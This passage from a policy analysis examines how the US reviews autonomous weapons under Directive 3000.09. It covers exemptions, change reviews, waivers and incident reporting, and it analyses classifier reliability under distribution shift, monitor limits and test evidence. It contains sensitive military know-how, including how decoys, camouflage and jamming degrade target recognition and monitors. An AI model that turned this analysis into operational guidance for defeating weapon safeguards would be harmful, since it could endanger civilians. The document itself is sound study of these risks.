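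The 2023 revision extended the defensive exemptions to less structured situations. The earlier version covered only weapons that defended staffed bases or were aboard the crewed platforms they protected. The revision added networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from what it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. A weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship is exempt only for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles omits this condition. An uncrewed supply truck could carry a supervised gun that fires at approaching drones and cars as it drives through a town, where streets full of civilian cars are much less structured than open sea. Its developers could still argue that the gun needs no senior review.

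Exempt weapons still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary purchasing process. Pentagon purchasing rules must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding.

### When a weapon cannot keep to its limits

Under the terminate-or-ask rule, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the engagement or ask the operator. The rule is easiest to apply to limits that a machine can measure. A drone with 90 minutes to search can stop when its clock reaches 90. It can also compare its satellite position with a boundary on a map, although an enemy who feeds it false navigation signals may lead it across the boundary without the drone detecting the error. A constraint such as "attack only if no fishing boats are near" is much harder to apply, because the drone has to recognise fishing boats and may do so badly. Engineers can add a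 run-time monitor to check the limits during flight, but the monitor would also have to recognise fishing boats to check this one.

A rule that makes a weapon stop or consult an operator when it is outside its limits does not catch confident mistakes. Suppose a drone classifies a ferry as a frigate with 99 per cent confidence, inside its approved area and with an hour of its approved time left. It is within every limit it can measure, so the rule is not triggered. Consulting an operator also requires a working data link and an operator with enough time to look. When the link is down, the drone can only end the engagement.

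### What commanders may change

Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region such as the Pacific, must use a weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing, certification, training, doctrine and approval as an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. They must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval.

The second duty stops a unit from turning an exempt weapon into one that needs review. For example, a supervised gun that protects a base from rockets would need approval from the senior officials if its crew moved it forward to support an attack on an enemy position, because it would no longer be defending a base. It would also need approval if technicians changed its software so that it selected people, because it would no longer be limited to materiel. Approval would be required even if the gun had performed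 perfectly at the base.

The directive is less clear about changes within an exempt category. A gun moved from a desert base to one beside a town remains exempt, so senior officials do not have to approve the move. The commander still has to consider whether the tests covered anything like a town, but the directive sets no specific penalty for a commander who misjudges this.

### Who decides that a change is substantial

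A modified version of an approved weapon has to go through both rounds again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, so that it falls outside the earlier approval.

The definition is partly circular. A change is substantial if it falls outside the approved scope, and the scope depends on how officials worded the approval. An approval for "maritime targets" allows many more changes than one for six named classes of warship. Approvals are rarely public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials usually write broad or narrow ones.

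The directive does not specify who decides whether a change is substantial. In practice the service that owns the weapon decides first, because the services submit weapons "for which approval is required" and so must judge which ones those are. The service usually wants the update soon, and enemies may be adapting to the old version. The working group can advise, but only when the service asks. The requirement to document an exemption does not cover this decision, so the directive would let a service conclude that an update was minor without recording why. Other Pentagon rules may require a record, but the senior officials might never learn that there was a question about whether the change was substantial.

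Small updates can add up to a substantial change. Suppose a service updates a drone's software ten times, and each update changes the drone's decision in 2 per cent of test scenes. No single update looks substantial, but together they could change the decision in up to 20 per cent of scenes. Under the directive, the service should compare each new version with the one officials approved. If it compared each version only with the previous one, it would miss the cumulative change.

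Reviewers could remove much of the doubt by writing measurable limits into the approval. For example, they could require a new review if a drone mistook more than 1 in 1,000 civilian ships for warships. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar for medical software that uses AI. It can approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new application. War is less predictable than a hospital, but a threshold for errors would be useful in both. The directive neither requires nor forbids such limits.

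### Testing after software changes

Changes to a weapon may need new tests even when they don't need a new senior review. After the weapon's first operational tests, its owner must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation where feasible. The testers also look for new operating states.

An operating state describes what the weapon is doing. A simple attack drone might have four states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A state transition matrix records which changes between states are possible. This drone can go from searching to tracking and from tracking to attacking, but not straight from searching to attacking. If an update added a fifth state, such as waiting on the ground, testers would have to examine how the drone behaves in it. An update that let the drone attack without tracking first would change the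 matrix, and the whole weapon might need new operational tests.

This scheme suits software that follows explicit rules better than machine learning. Retraining the drone's classifier, the model that decides what an object is, leaves all four states and the matrix unchanged. But it can change which ships cause the drone to switch from tracking to attacking, which may matter far more than adding a state. The general rule about safety features still gives testers grounds to examine the new classifier thoroughly, but the specific triggers for further tests would probably not require it.

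The Department of Defense's stricter 2012 wording required a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check whether a change has broken anything, and integrated testing of each new state. The 2023 version calls for the "best-available" methods and for "appropriate and tailored" tests of new states, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief tester, decides. This flexibility is reasonable when updates range from a spelling correction to a new classifier, but it also makes the quality of testing depend on the chief tester's staff and money. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

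The other difficulty is that testing may not keep up with retraining. The 2023 directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data. Wood and Hamilton point out that forces have good reason to retrain models on recent data from the front, but testing one version can take longer than producing the next. If retraining takes two weeks and testing takes six, three newer versions will exist by the time the testers finish. Even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways hard to trace, so testers cannot safely assume that the newer versions behave like the one they tested.

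Wood and Hamilton oppose simply cutting the rules, because many that look unnecessary exist because of mishaps, some deadly. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development and problems are found before engineers build on them. This would probably shorten reviews and avoid some expensive redesign. But companies could ignore the advice, and an adviser who has helped shape a weapon would find it hard to judge it independently. The proposal could give the senior officials earlier and better evidence, but they would still need testers with no stake in the result.

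### Skipping the review in an emergency

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the weapon to go through the missed review later.

A waiver covers only the senior officials' review and its requirements. The rules on testing, the duties of commanders and the terminate-or-ask rule still apply. The 2012 clause explicitly excluded legal review from the waiver, so lawyers had to examine even urgent weapons. The 2023 clause has no such exclusion, but the services must still carry out legal reviews under a separate part of the directive that the waiver does not cover. In practice, when a weapon has a waiver, senior officials no longer have to verify that the lawyers have finished.

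The defence act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. A weapon could therefore be used for most of a short campaign before Congress learns of the waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last, according to *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

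Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that this law does not require the Pentagon to send an update if a waiver continues past the date in the notice, and they recommend requiring one. They also note that the Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 does not directly address the directive's waiver process. The draft would write detailed standards for autonomous weapons into law, and it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive the review if the bill passed.

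### Reports after an unintended engagement

Directive 3000.09 defines an unintended engagement but has no procedure for reporting one, so reports fall under other rules. Directive 2311.01, which covers the Pentagon's law of war programme, requires personnel to report an incident up the chain of command if credible information suggests a possible war crime or other violation of the law of war. Commanders do not have to establish a violation first. But a technical error is not necessarily a violation, so a weapon could hit the wrong boat without this directive requiring a report.

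Safety investigations cover accidents where nobody suspects a crime. Their purpose is to prevent future accidents, and investigators can generally promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them. The Pentagon grades accidents mainly by the cost of the damage and the severity of injuries, and the most serious accidents get the fullest investigations.

A near miss can therefore receive little attention. If a drone attacks a ferry and misses, the attack still counts as an unintended engagement under the directive. But it may not be a suspected violation of the law of war, and as an accident, its only loss is the drone. The miss is still evidence of the same classifier fault as a hit would be.

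The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, NOTUS noted. A shared record would help most when several services use the same software, since one service's near miss could prompt another to test for the fault. It would work only if operators recognised near misses, which is difficult when a weapon is out of sight.

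### A hypothetical case: a munition approved for the open sea

Suppose the US Navy has a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area and dives onto a target it finds. It selects its own targets and is used to attack ships, not for defence, so no exemption applies. Senior officials have approved it for use against six classes of enemy warship on open sea, at least 50 kilometres from any coast. It may search up to 400 square kilometres for up to 90 minutes. The crew that launches it can cancel an attack over a data link. The officials expected the enemy to use floating decoys and jam satellite navigation.

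Two of the warships take shelter in a port full of ferries and fishing boats, and a commander wants to send the munition after them. The targets and software are the same, but the environment has changed. The rule covers "modified versions" of a weapon and lists missions and environments among the relevant changes. Either can change while the hardware and software stay the same, so the argument that no new review is necessary because nobody has modified this weapon is weak. However, the review procedure was written for development programmes and offers little guidance to a commander who has to decide tonight.

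The answer is clearer under the duty to use weapons consistently with their testing. Nobody has tested the munition among ferries, so the commander should not use it there, whether or not the change counts as substantial. The terminate-or-ask rule would not prevent the attack, because if the crew entered the harbour as the search area, the munition would be inside its limits when it arrived.

**A retrained classifier.** The enemy repaints its ships and changes the shape of their masts, and the munition starts failing to recognise them. The manufacturer retrains the classifier on new images. In tests, it now recognises 95 per cent of warships, up from 80 per cent, but it also mistakes 5 in 1,000 merchant ships for warships, up from 1 in 1,000.

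If the munition examines 40 merchant ships during a search and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰,

where p is the error rate for one ship. The result is about 4 per cent for the old classifier and 18 per cent for the new one. An engineer who looked at recognition of warships would call the update an improvement. An official who had approved the weapon because it posed little risk to merchant ships would probably call it a substantial change. The Navy must retest the munition in either case, but the directive leaves it to the Navy, at least at first, to decide whether the senior officials should see the results.

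**Land vehicles.** An army unit asks for a version that attacks armoured vehicles. The targets, environment and mission all change, so the classifier must change too. This version clearly needs both rounds of the senior review. If the unit cannot wait, the Deputy Secretary could grant a waiver, but the testing rules would still apply and Congress would have to be told of the waiver within 30 days.

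The army could avoid the review by making the land version semi-autonomous, so that an operator selected each vehicle. To qualify for this exemption, the developers would have to remove the autonomous mode. If they kept it and told crews to use it only at sea, the weapon would still have a mode meant for autonomous use, and its existing approval would not cover land targets.

The enemy might jam the munition's data link halfway through a search on open sea. A lost link does not by itself require an autonomous weapon to stop. The munition may continue only if it can still finish within the limits that its commander and operator intended. If the commander launched it on the understanding that the crew would watch every attack, it must break off, because the crew can no longer do so. If the commander had accepted that it might continue alone, and the approval allowed this, it may carry on until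 the 90 minutes are up. The navy would have to settle this before launch and program the munition accordingly, because nobody can send it instructions once the link is lost.

The officials also did not expect an enemy to jam the link. If jamming becomes routine, the Navy has to consider whether the countermeasures it now expects differ substantially from those in the approval. An enemy can therefore move a weapon outside its approved envelope even if the weapon's owner changes nothing.

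### British policy and Article 36

Britain bases its approvals more on risk than on the category of weapon. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, covers all military uses of AI, including decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upwards, in some cases to ministers. A British version of the munition would therefore face scrutiny because of what it might do, even if an operator selected its targets. The people closest to a project make the first assessment of its risk, which is a weakness similar to that of the American system.

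Britain also has a treaty obligation under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and conducts its legal reviews under Pentagon policy. Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings.

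A legal review under Article 36 is narrower than the American senior review. Lawyers could find the munition lawful because commanders can use it in ways that distinguish warships from civilian vessels, even if nobody has settled how to train its crews or monitor its software. The treaty also refers to a "new" weapon without saying when a modified weapon counts as new. In its 2006 guide to such reviews, the Red Cross advises states to also review modifications that alter a weapon's function. Retraining a classifier seems to be such a modification, but each state decides for itself.

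Lawyers assess a weapon in its normal or expected use. If they approved a munition for the open sea, the commander would therefore have to judge whether a harbour attack was lawful, and would need to know how often the munition misidentifies a ferry as a warship.

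## Why autonomous systems lose reliability outside tested conditions

An autonomous system's error rate is measured in particular surroundings and can change when those surroundings change, even if the software stays the same. A commander cannot tell from a munition's record on the open sea how often it would mistake a ferry for a warship in a harbour. Much of the theory behind this comes from statistics and applies equally to self-driving cars and medical scanners. The problem is worse in war because an enemy looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails.

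### Distribution shift

Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, such as thousands of radar images of known vehicles, and hold some back to test it. The test result predicts performance in use only if the new inputs resemble the old ones and arrive in similar proportions. A departure from this is a distribution shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish several kinds. If x is what the sensor records and y is the correct label, they are:

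- Covariate shift. The inputs, p(x), change, but the correct label for any given input, p(y|x), does not. This happens when developers train a camera model on daytime images and a unit uses it at night.
- Label shift. The mix of objects, p(y), changes, but each kind of object looks the same as before. A patrol boat that moves from a naval exercise area to a fishing ground will encounter far more trawlers.
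- Concept shift. The inputs stay the same, but their correct labels change. An army might start to carry shells in ordinary lorries, for example.

Hodge and colleagues also distinguish a system's operating domain from the part of that domain its model has learned well. A weapon can be inside its approved envelope and still receive inputs that its model handles badly. Suppose officials approve a drone for coastal waters in all weather, but only a dozen of its training images show sleet. In a sleet storm, the drone would pass a check of its position and the weather, even though its model might perform poorly.

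### How far accuracy can fall

Radar images of vehicles provide some of the clearest public evidence. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes received by a moving aircraft or satellite into a picture, and it works at night and through cloud. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the usual test, in which researchers train a classifier on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and test it on images taken from 15 degrees. Harder versions test it at 30 or 45 degrees.

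*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by China's National University of Defense Technology, reports that recent methods score close to the maximum on the usual test. Performance often drops when the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor changes. Even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly.

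Researchers at US Navy and Air Force laboratories measured such a drop. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 copies of one neural network to distinguish ten types of vehicle. The copies differed only in their random starting values. All of them learned from simulated images with heavy added noise, and the researchers then tried them on other images:

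| Test images | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar angles, no added noise | 72.9% | 94.4% | 99.6% |
| Real, similar angles | 69.9% | 78.9% | 86.5% |
| Real, about 30 degrees | 10.5% | 53.9% | 95.6% |

The average in the last row is imprecise because it comes from only 114 images of two vehicle types. The middle row probably overstates accuracy a little, because the researchers chose the amount of noise by checking results on some of the same real images. Without the noise, accuracy on those images was between 11 and 26 per cent.

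The spread in the last row matters as much as the average. Two of the networks classified 80 and 81 per cent of the real images correctly at familiar angles, so a tester would have rated them about equal, but at the steeper angle they scored 68 and 45 per cent.

### Why a model may give no warning

A classifier usually reports a confidence with each answer, and it would be convenient if this fell whenever the input was unfamiliar. The usual calculation does not guarantee that. The network gives each category k a score z_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

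p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a model has only two categories, frigate and tanker, and its camera records an offshore drilling platform. If the platform's mast and deck equipment produce a score of 6 for frigate and 1 for tanker, the model reports a frigate with 99.3 per cent confidence. The figure means that the platform resembles a frigate much more than a tanker, but it does not compare the platform with objects outside the two categories.

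*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that a classifier's confidence is not a reliable sign of whether an input resembles its training data. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because nothing in its training required it to learn what makes an aeroplane different from both. It may also have low confidence when a familiar object is hard to classify. A frigate half hidden by a tanker is ambiguous even if the training images contained hundreds of both.

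### The same classifier among more civilians

Reliability can fall sharply even if every object looks as it did in training. Suppose a classifier detects 95 per cent of hostile vessels and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others. The table shows its results for 2,000 vessels in two places.

| | Half are hostile | 1 in 200 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vessels | 1,000 | 10 |
| Other vessels | 1,000 | 1,990 |
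| Correct alarms | 950 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 10 | 19.9 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99% | 32% |

In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and h the share of vessels that are hostile, the share of alarms that are right is

dh / (dh + f(1 − h)).

The sensor and software are identical in both places. About two in three alarms on the fishing ground are false because there are so many more harmless vessels to misclassify. For 99 per cent of alarms there to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 21,000.

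Overall accuracy, the usual measure, does not reveal the problem. The classifier labels 97 per cent of vessels correctly in the first place and 99 per cent in the second, so its accuracy rises while its alarms become less trustworthy. A component that detects unfamiliar inputs would not help either, because the training data included trawlers. An engineer can detect this change, known as label shift, only by examining many contacts together or by knowing the local traffic.

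The calculation explains much of the value of a structured environment. A commander who keeps a weapon away from shipping lanes makes each of its alarms far more likely to be correct, even though its classifier is no better.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, which is about 3/n for large n. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

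Even a low error rate may not be low enough. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces sounds safe to most people. But if the weapon encounters friendly forces millions of times during a campaign, it could attack them hundreds of times.

The bound also holds only for the conditions the testers sampled, and only if the trials are independent. Three hundred flights over one desert range in one dry month provide little evidence of reliability in snow. If they all use the same ten target vehicles, they also provide less evidence about other vehicles than 300 independent trials would.

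Testing every combination of conditions is seldom possible. Six conditions, such as light, weather, sea state, clutter, type of target and jamming, with four values each, give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Running 300 trials of each would take more than 1.2 million trials. Engineers can reduce the work by testing only enough combinations to cover every pair of values, which takes about 20. But they may then miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as dusk, rain and a particular type of jamming.

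Software also has internal combinations to test. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless. Testers can also overlook a well-known condition. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line.

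Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but the simulated world has to resemble the real one. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) presents a simulator that produces 21,600 radar images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. According to the paper, even slow, detailed simulators fail to cover the full variety of real measurements, and fast, crude ones can miss it altogether. A million simulated trials can therefore give a precise failure rate that does not hold in real conditions.

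### What an adapting enemy changes

An enemy can alter every number in the vessel calculation. Zhou and colleagues list camouflage and electronic jamming among the problems that radar recognition still faces. On the fishing ground with 10 hostile vessels in 2,000, camouflage that cut the detection rate from 95 to 50 per cent would reduce the share of alarms that were correct from 32 to 20 per cent. If the enemy instead added 100 decoys, half of which triggered an alarm, the share would fall to 12 per cent. An enemy with no decoys could also lower the share by moving its ships from open water to the fishing ground.

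The test bound is affected more, because it holds only if failures occur as often in use as in trials. Suppose a certain arrangement of metal reflectors makes a classifier label any vessel a warship, and something like it occurs by chance in 1 of 10,000 encounters. There is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 random trials would miss it, and a record with no failures would then support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. An enemy who discovers the arrangement can put it on every cheap barge, and the classifier will then fail in nearly every encounter with those barges.

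Testers can have people attack the weapon as an enemy would, and Directive 3000.09 requires tests against adaptive adversaries. These tests find faults that random trials miss, but the 3/n bound still does not hold, because the testers' attacks are not a random sample of those the weapon will face.

### Written specifications

If a system's reliability depends on its operating conditions, those conditions should be written down. Osborne and Hawkins argue in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that this matters more for autonomous machines than for ordinary ones, whose operators can react to surprises. They propose specifying three things together: the surroundings, the machine's autonomous capabilities and the scenarios in which it will use them.

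It may be impossible to list every feature of an operating environment. Even for an office robot, engineers could record the colour, texture and opacity of every door. Osborne and Hawkins recommend starting with broad entries such as "moisture" and adding detail when a safety analysis shows that it matters. Rain on a lens and water on a floor are different hazards, and engineers can assess them only after choosing the camera and the tyres.

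Military engineers have fewer templates to start from. *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) found that existing schemes for classifying operating conditions were mostly for road vehicles and omitted factors such as bird strikes and weather at altitude. The paper proposes a scheme for land and air that grades surroundings from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging).

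*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) collects 565 questions about risk for the US Navy. Contract writers can turn them into requirements, and commanders can use them as a checklist. Some concern whether tests represented the real environment, and others whether a mission's length or extent would invalidate the earlier risk assessment.

### Limits on time and area

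Limits on time and area reduce harm even from unforeseen faults. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had a fault that made them attack civilian radars, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find one.

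Each of these weapons can hit at most one wrong target because it destroys itself. A reusable drone with the same fault could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Tight limits don't change the error rate per contact, but they reduce the number of contacts and shots.

### Run-time monitors and simpler controllers

A run-time monitor checks the system while it is working. In a common design, a complex controller flies a drone in normal conditions while the monitor tracks a few quantities such as height, speed and distance from a boundary. If the drone gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that can only level the aircraft and turn it back. Because the simpler controller does less, engineers can examine it much more thoroughly than the complex one, sometimes with mathematical proof.

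The monitor has to trigger the fallback early enough for it to work. If a drone flies at 50 metres per second and needs six seconds to turn, it may travel 300 metres before it changes direction. The monitor must therefore trigger the fallback at least 300 metres inside the boundary, and further if the drone's position is uncertain.

Like the terminate-or-ask rule, this design works better for enforcing physical limits than for identifying targets, because no simple and trustworthy controller can tell a warship from a ferry when the complex classifier cannot. The fallback can withhold fire, but only after the monitor detects some sign that the classifier is wrong.

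### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors estimate how unusual an input is. Rainey and colleagues tried a method that compares a network's internal representation of an image with those of its training images. The method flags the image as unfamiliar if even the nearest training representation is too far away.

The flags were a poor guide to accuracy. For one network, the method flagged 66 per cent of the simulated images without added noise, although the network classified 98 per cent of them correctly. It flagged only 30 per cent of the real images at similar angles, of which the network classified 69 per cent correctly. A weapon that stopped at every flag would have stopped more often on the set it classified more accurately. The flags did contain some information. The method flagged 88 per cent of the real images at about 30 degrees, where the same network was right only 26 per cent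 of the time. At the familiar angles, the network was right on 76 per cent of the unflagged real images and 52 per cent of the flagged ones.

Li and colleagues used everyday photographs to test methods that detect unfamiliar images from a model's own uncertainty. When the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images as familiar, the methods also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average. At those error rates, a drone's monitor that encountered 100 familiar objects and 10 unfamiliar ones would raise about five false alerts and miss at least six of the unfamiliar objects. Weapons may use better methods than the published ones, but there is no public evidence of a method that works reliably on whatever an enemy might build.

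Larger models trained on more data did better, but progress was slow on unfamiliar objects that resembled familiar ones. Another remedy is to include unfamiliar objects in training and train the model to assign them low confidence. In experiments by Li and colleagues, this improved detection of unfamiliar objects on most test sets but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered images of familiar objects. A navy that used this remedy might get a classifier that was less confident about unfamiliar vessels but also recognised fewer warships in fog.

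That trade-off exists because detecting an unfamiliar input and coping with it are separate problems, as the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. A military would usually prefer a model that still works in fog, but it would want an alert when the model encounters a type of ship for the first time.

Hodge and colleagues note that a detector built into the classifier is efficient, but its performance depends closely on the classifier's. A separate detector checks the classifier independently but often works with only one model, so engineers may have to rebuild it after retraining. They recommend setting numerical targets for missed and false alerts, because developers can't test whether a detector meets a requirement to be "robust".

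### When stopping is dangerous

Osborne and Hawkins consider it inevitable that autonomous systems will sometimes leave the environments specified for them. Every monitor therefore needs a safe response to trigger, such as handing control to a person, carrying out a manoeuvre that minimises risk, or continuing with fewer functions.

In combat, stopping can be the worst choice. A ground vehicle that halts under fire is an easy target and may block the road for the vehicles behind it. The enemy may also capture it and study its software. A drone that flies home without a working radio may look like an attacker to its own side's air defences, and its route may reveal where its crew is. A loitering munition often cannot land at all, so it needs an empty place to crash or explode. Once an enemy learns that jamming sends every drone home, it can easily defeat them by jamming.

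Scharre describes three possible rules for a vehicle that loses contact with its operators. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people approved beforehand and does not defend itself with lethal force. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" one may attack targets that nobody has approved. Militaries have real reasons to want more than the fail-safe rule allows, but the other two rules give the vehicle more freedom when nobody can correct it.

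Limiting a system's functions is often the better compromise. A drone whose camera has iced over could keep relaying radio messages but lose its authority to fire. This approach works for scouts and armed patrols, but not for a gun that serves as a ship's last defense.

### Accidents that nobody foresaw

Some failures arise even when each part works roughly as its designers expected. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are "normal", meaning rare but inevitable over time, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means a failure spreads before people can intervene.

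Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. These failures happened within 13 seconds, but the operators took 2 hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve.

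Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons, and John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research made a related argument at a conference in 2014. Such weapons would be complex, act faster than people can follow and face opponents who try to make them fail. Weapons on opposing sides could also react to each other unpredictably. Interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a "flash crash" in 2010, when American share prices lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Stock exchanges now halt trading after sudden falls, but nobody can halt a war in the same way. Borrie added that a weapon that stopped obeying orders could disrupt operations without firing a shot, because troops would have to avoid it as they would a minefield.

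People make mistakes too. Soldiers shoot at their own side, and human supervisors can turn a small fault into a disaster. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 took over after a minor instrument failure, misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, killing all 228 people on board. If an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than a crew, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths.

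Scharre accepts that machines may fail less often than people but argues that their failures are more alike. Suppose 100 crews each have an independent 1 per cent chance of making one wrong attack on any day. They will average one wrong attack a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a million. Now suppose 100 drones share the same software, and on any day there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a condition that makes them all attack the wrong target. They will average only half as many wrong attacks, but about once every 200 days all 100 will make one. During a crisis between nuclear powers, 100 wrong attacks in one day could matter more than the lower average.

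Good organisation can make dangerous technology much safer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. By 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that every unit and every country with autonomous weapons could match this standard. SUBSAFE also deals mainly with water pressure and faulty materials, which, unlike an enemy, do not adapt to defeat it.

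The theory's main weakness is that it predicts accidents but not how often they will happen. Experts may not be able to estimate that frequency reliably. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. An official who approves a weapon because its estimated risk is tiny may be relying on a similarly unreliable estimate.

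Narrow operating envelopes offer better protection than confident estimates of reliability because they limit the damage from failures that nobody predicted. A missile that flies for a few minutes towards one radar can do little harm beyond what its single warhead causes, whatever the fault. This protection weakens when a military launches hundreds of such missiles with the same software, because one fault could then affect them all. A commander can limit this risk by launching them in small groups and checking the results before sending more, though there may be no time for this in a fast-moving battle.

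## What trials show about machines and their supervisors

Since 2020, trials of military autonomy have moved from simulators to real aircraft, vehicles and boats. In nearly all public trials, the organisers supplied some of the structure that a battlefield lacks, such as exact data about the opponent, a cleared stretch of water or a person ready to take the controls. Many military rules assume that an operator will notice when a machine leaves its envelope and act in time. Experiments on soldiers and civilians have tested parts of that assumption.

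### A simulated dogfight with perfect information

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, held the finals of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had written software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in one-on-one gun fights. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset. The software won all five fights, which started from neutral positions at various altitudes.

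In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest from the perspective of the laboratory that built the simulator. They concede that the winning software had some unrealistic advantages, "such as perfect state information". In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain that the software received its opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health with no sensor error, and could adjust its controls 50 times a second. A real fighter has to estimate most of this information from radar, cameras and the pilot's eyes, and can lose sight of an opponent altogether.

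The simulator also simplified the gun. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

where d is the distance in feet. It was therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. A fight ended when one aircraft ran out of health or after 300 seconds, and an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost.

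Heron's software won mainly by flying at the pilot and shooting accurately as the two aircraft first met. According to The Washington Times (2024), the software had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe in training. In the last fight, the pilot survived the early passes by turning sharply out of the plane of the fight, but still lost.

Five wins against one pilot is a small sample. Software that won only 55 per cent of such fights would still have a 5 per cent chance of winning all five. But the runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The trials are good evidence that software can outfly an expert when it knows exactly where everything is. They did not test whether the software could find and identify an opponent or cope with a jammed radar.

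### A real fighter with safety pilots

DARPA next put such software in the X-62A, a modified F-16 built for testing flight controls. The first flights were over several days in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and that month it flew against a crewed F-16.

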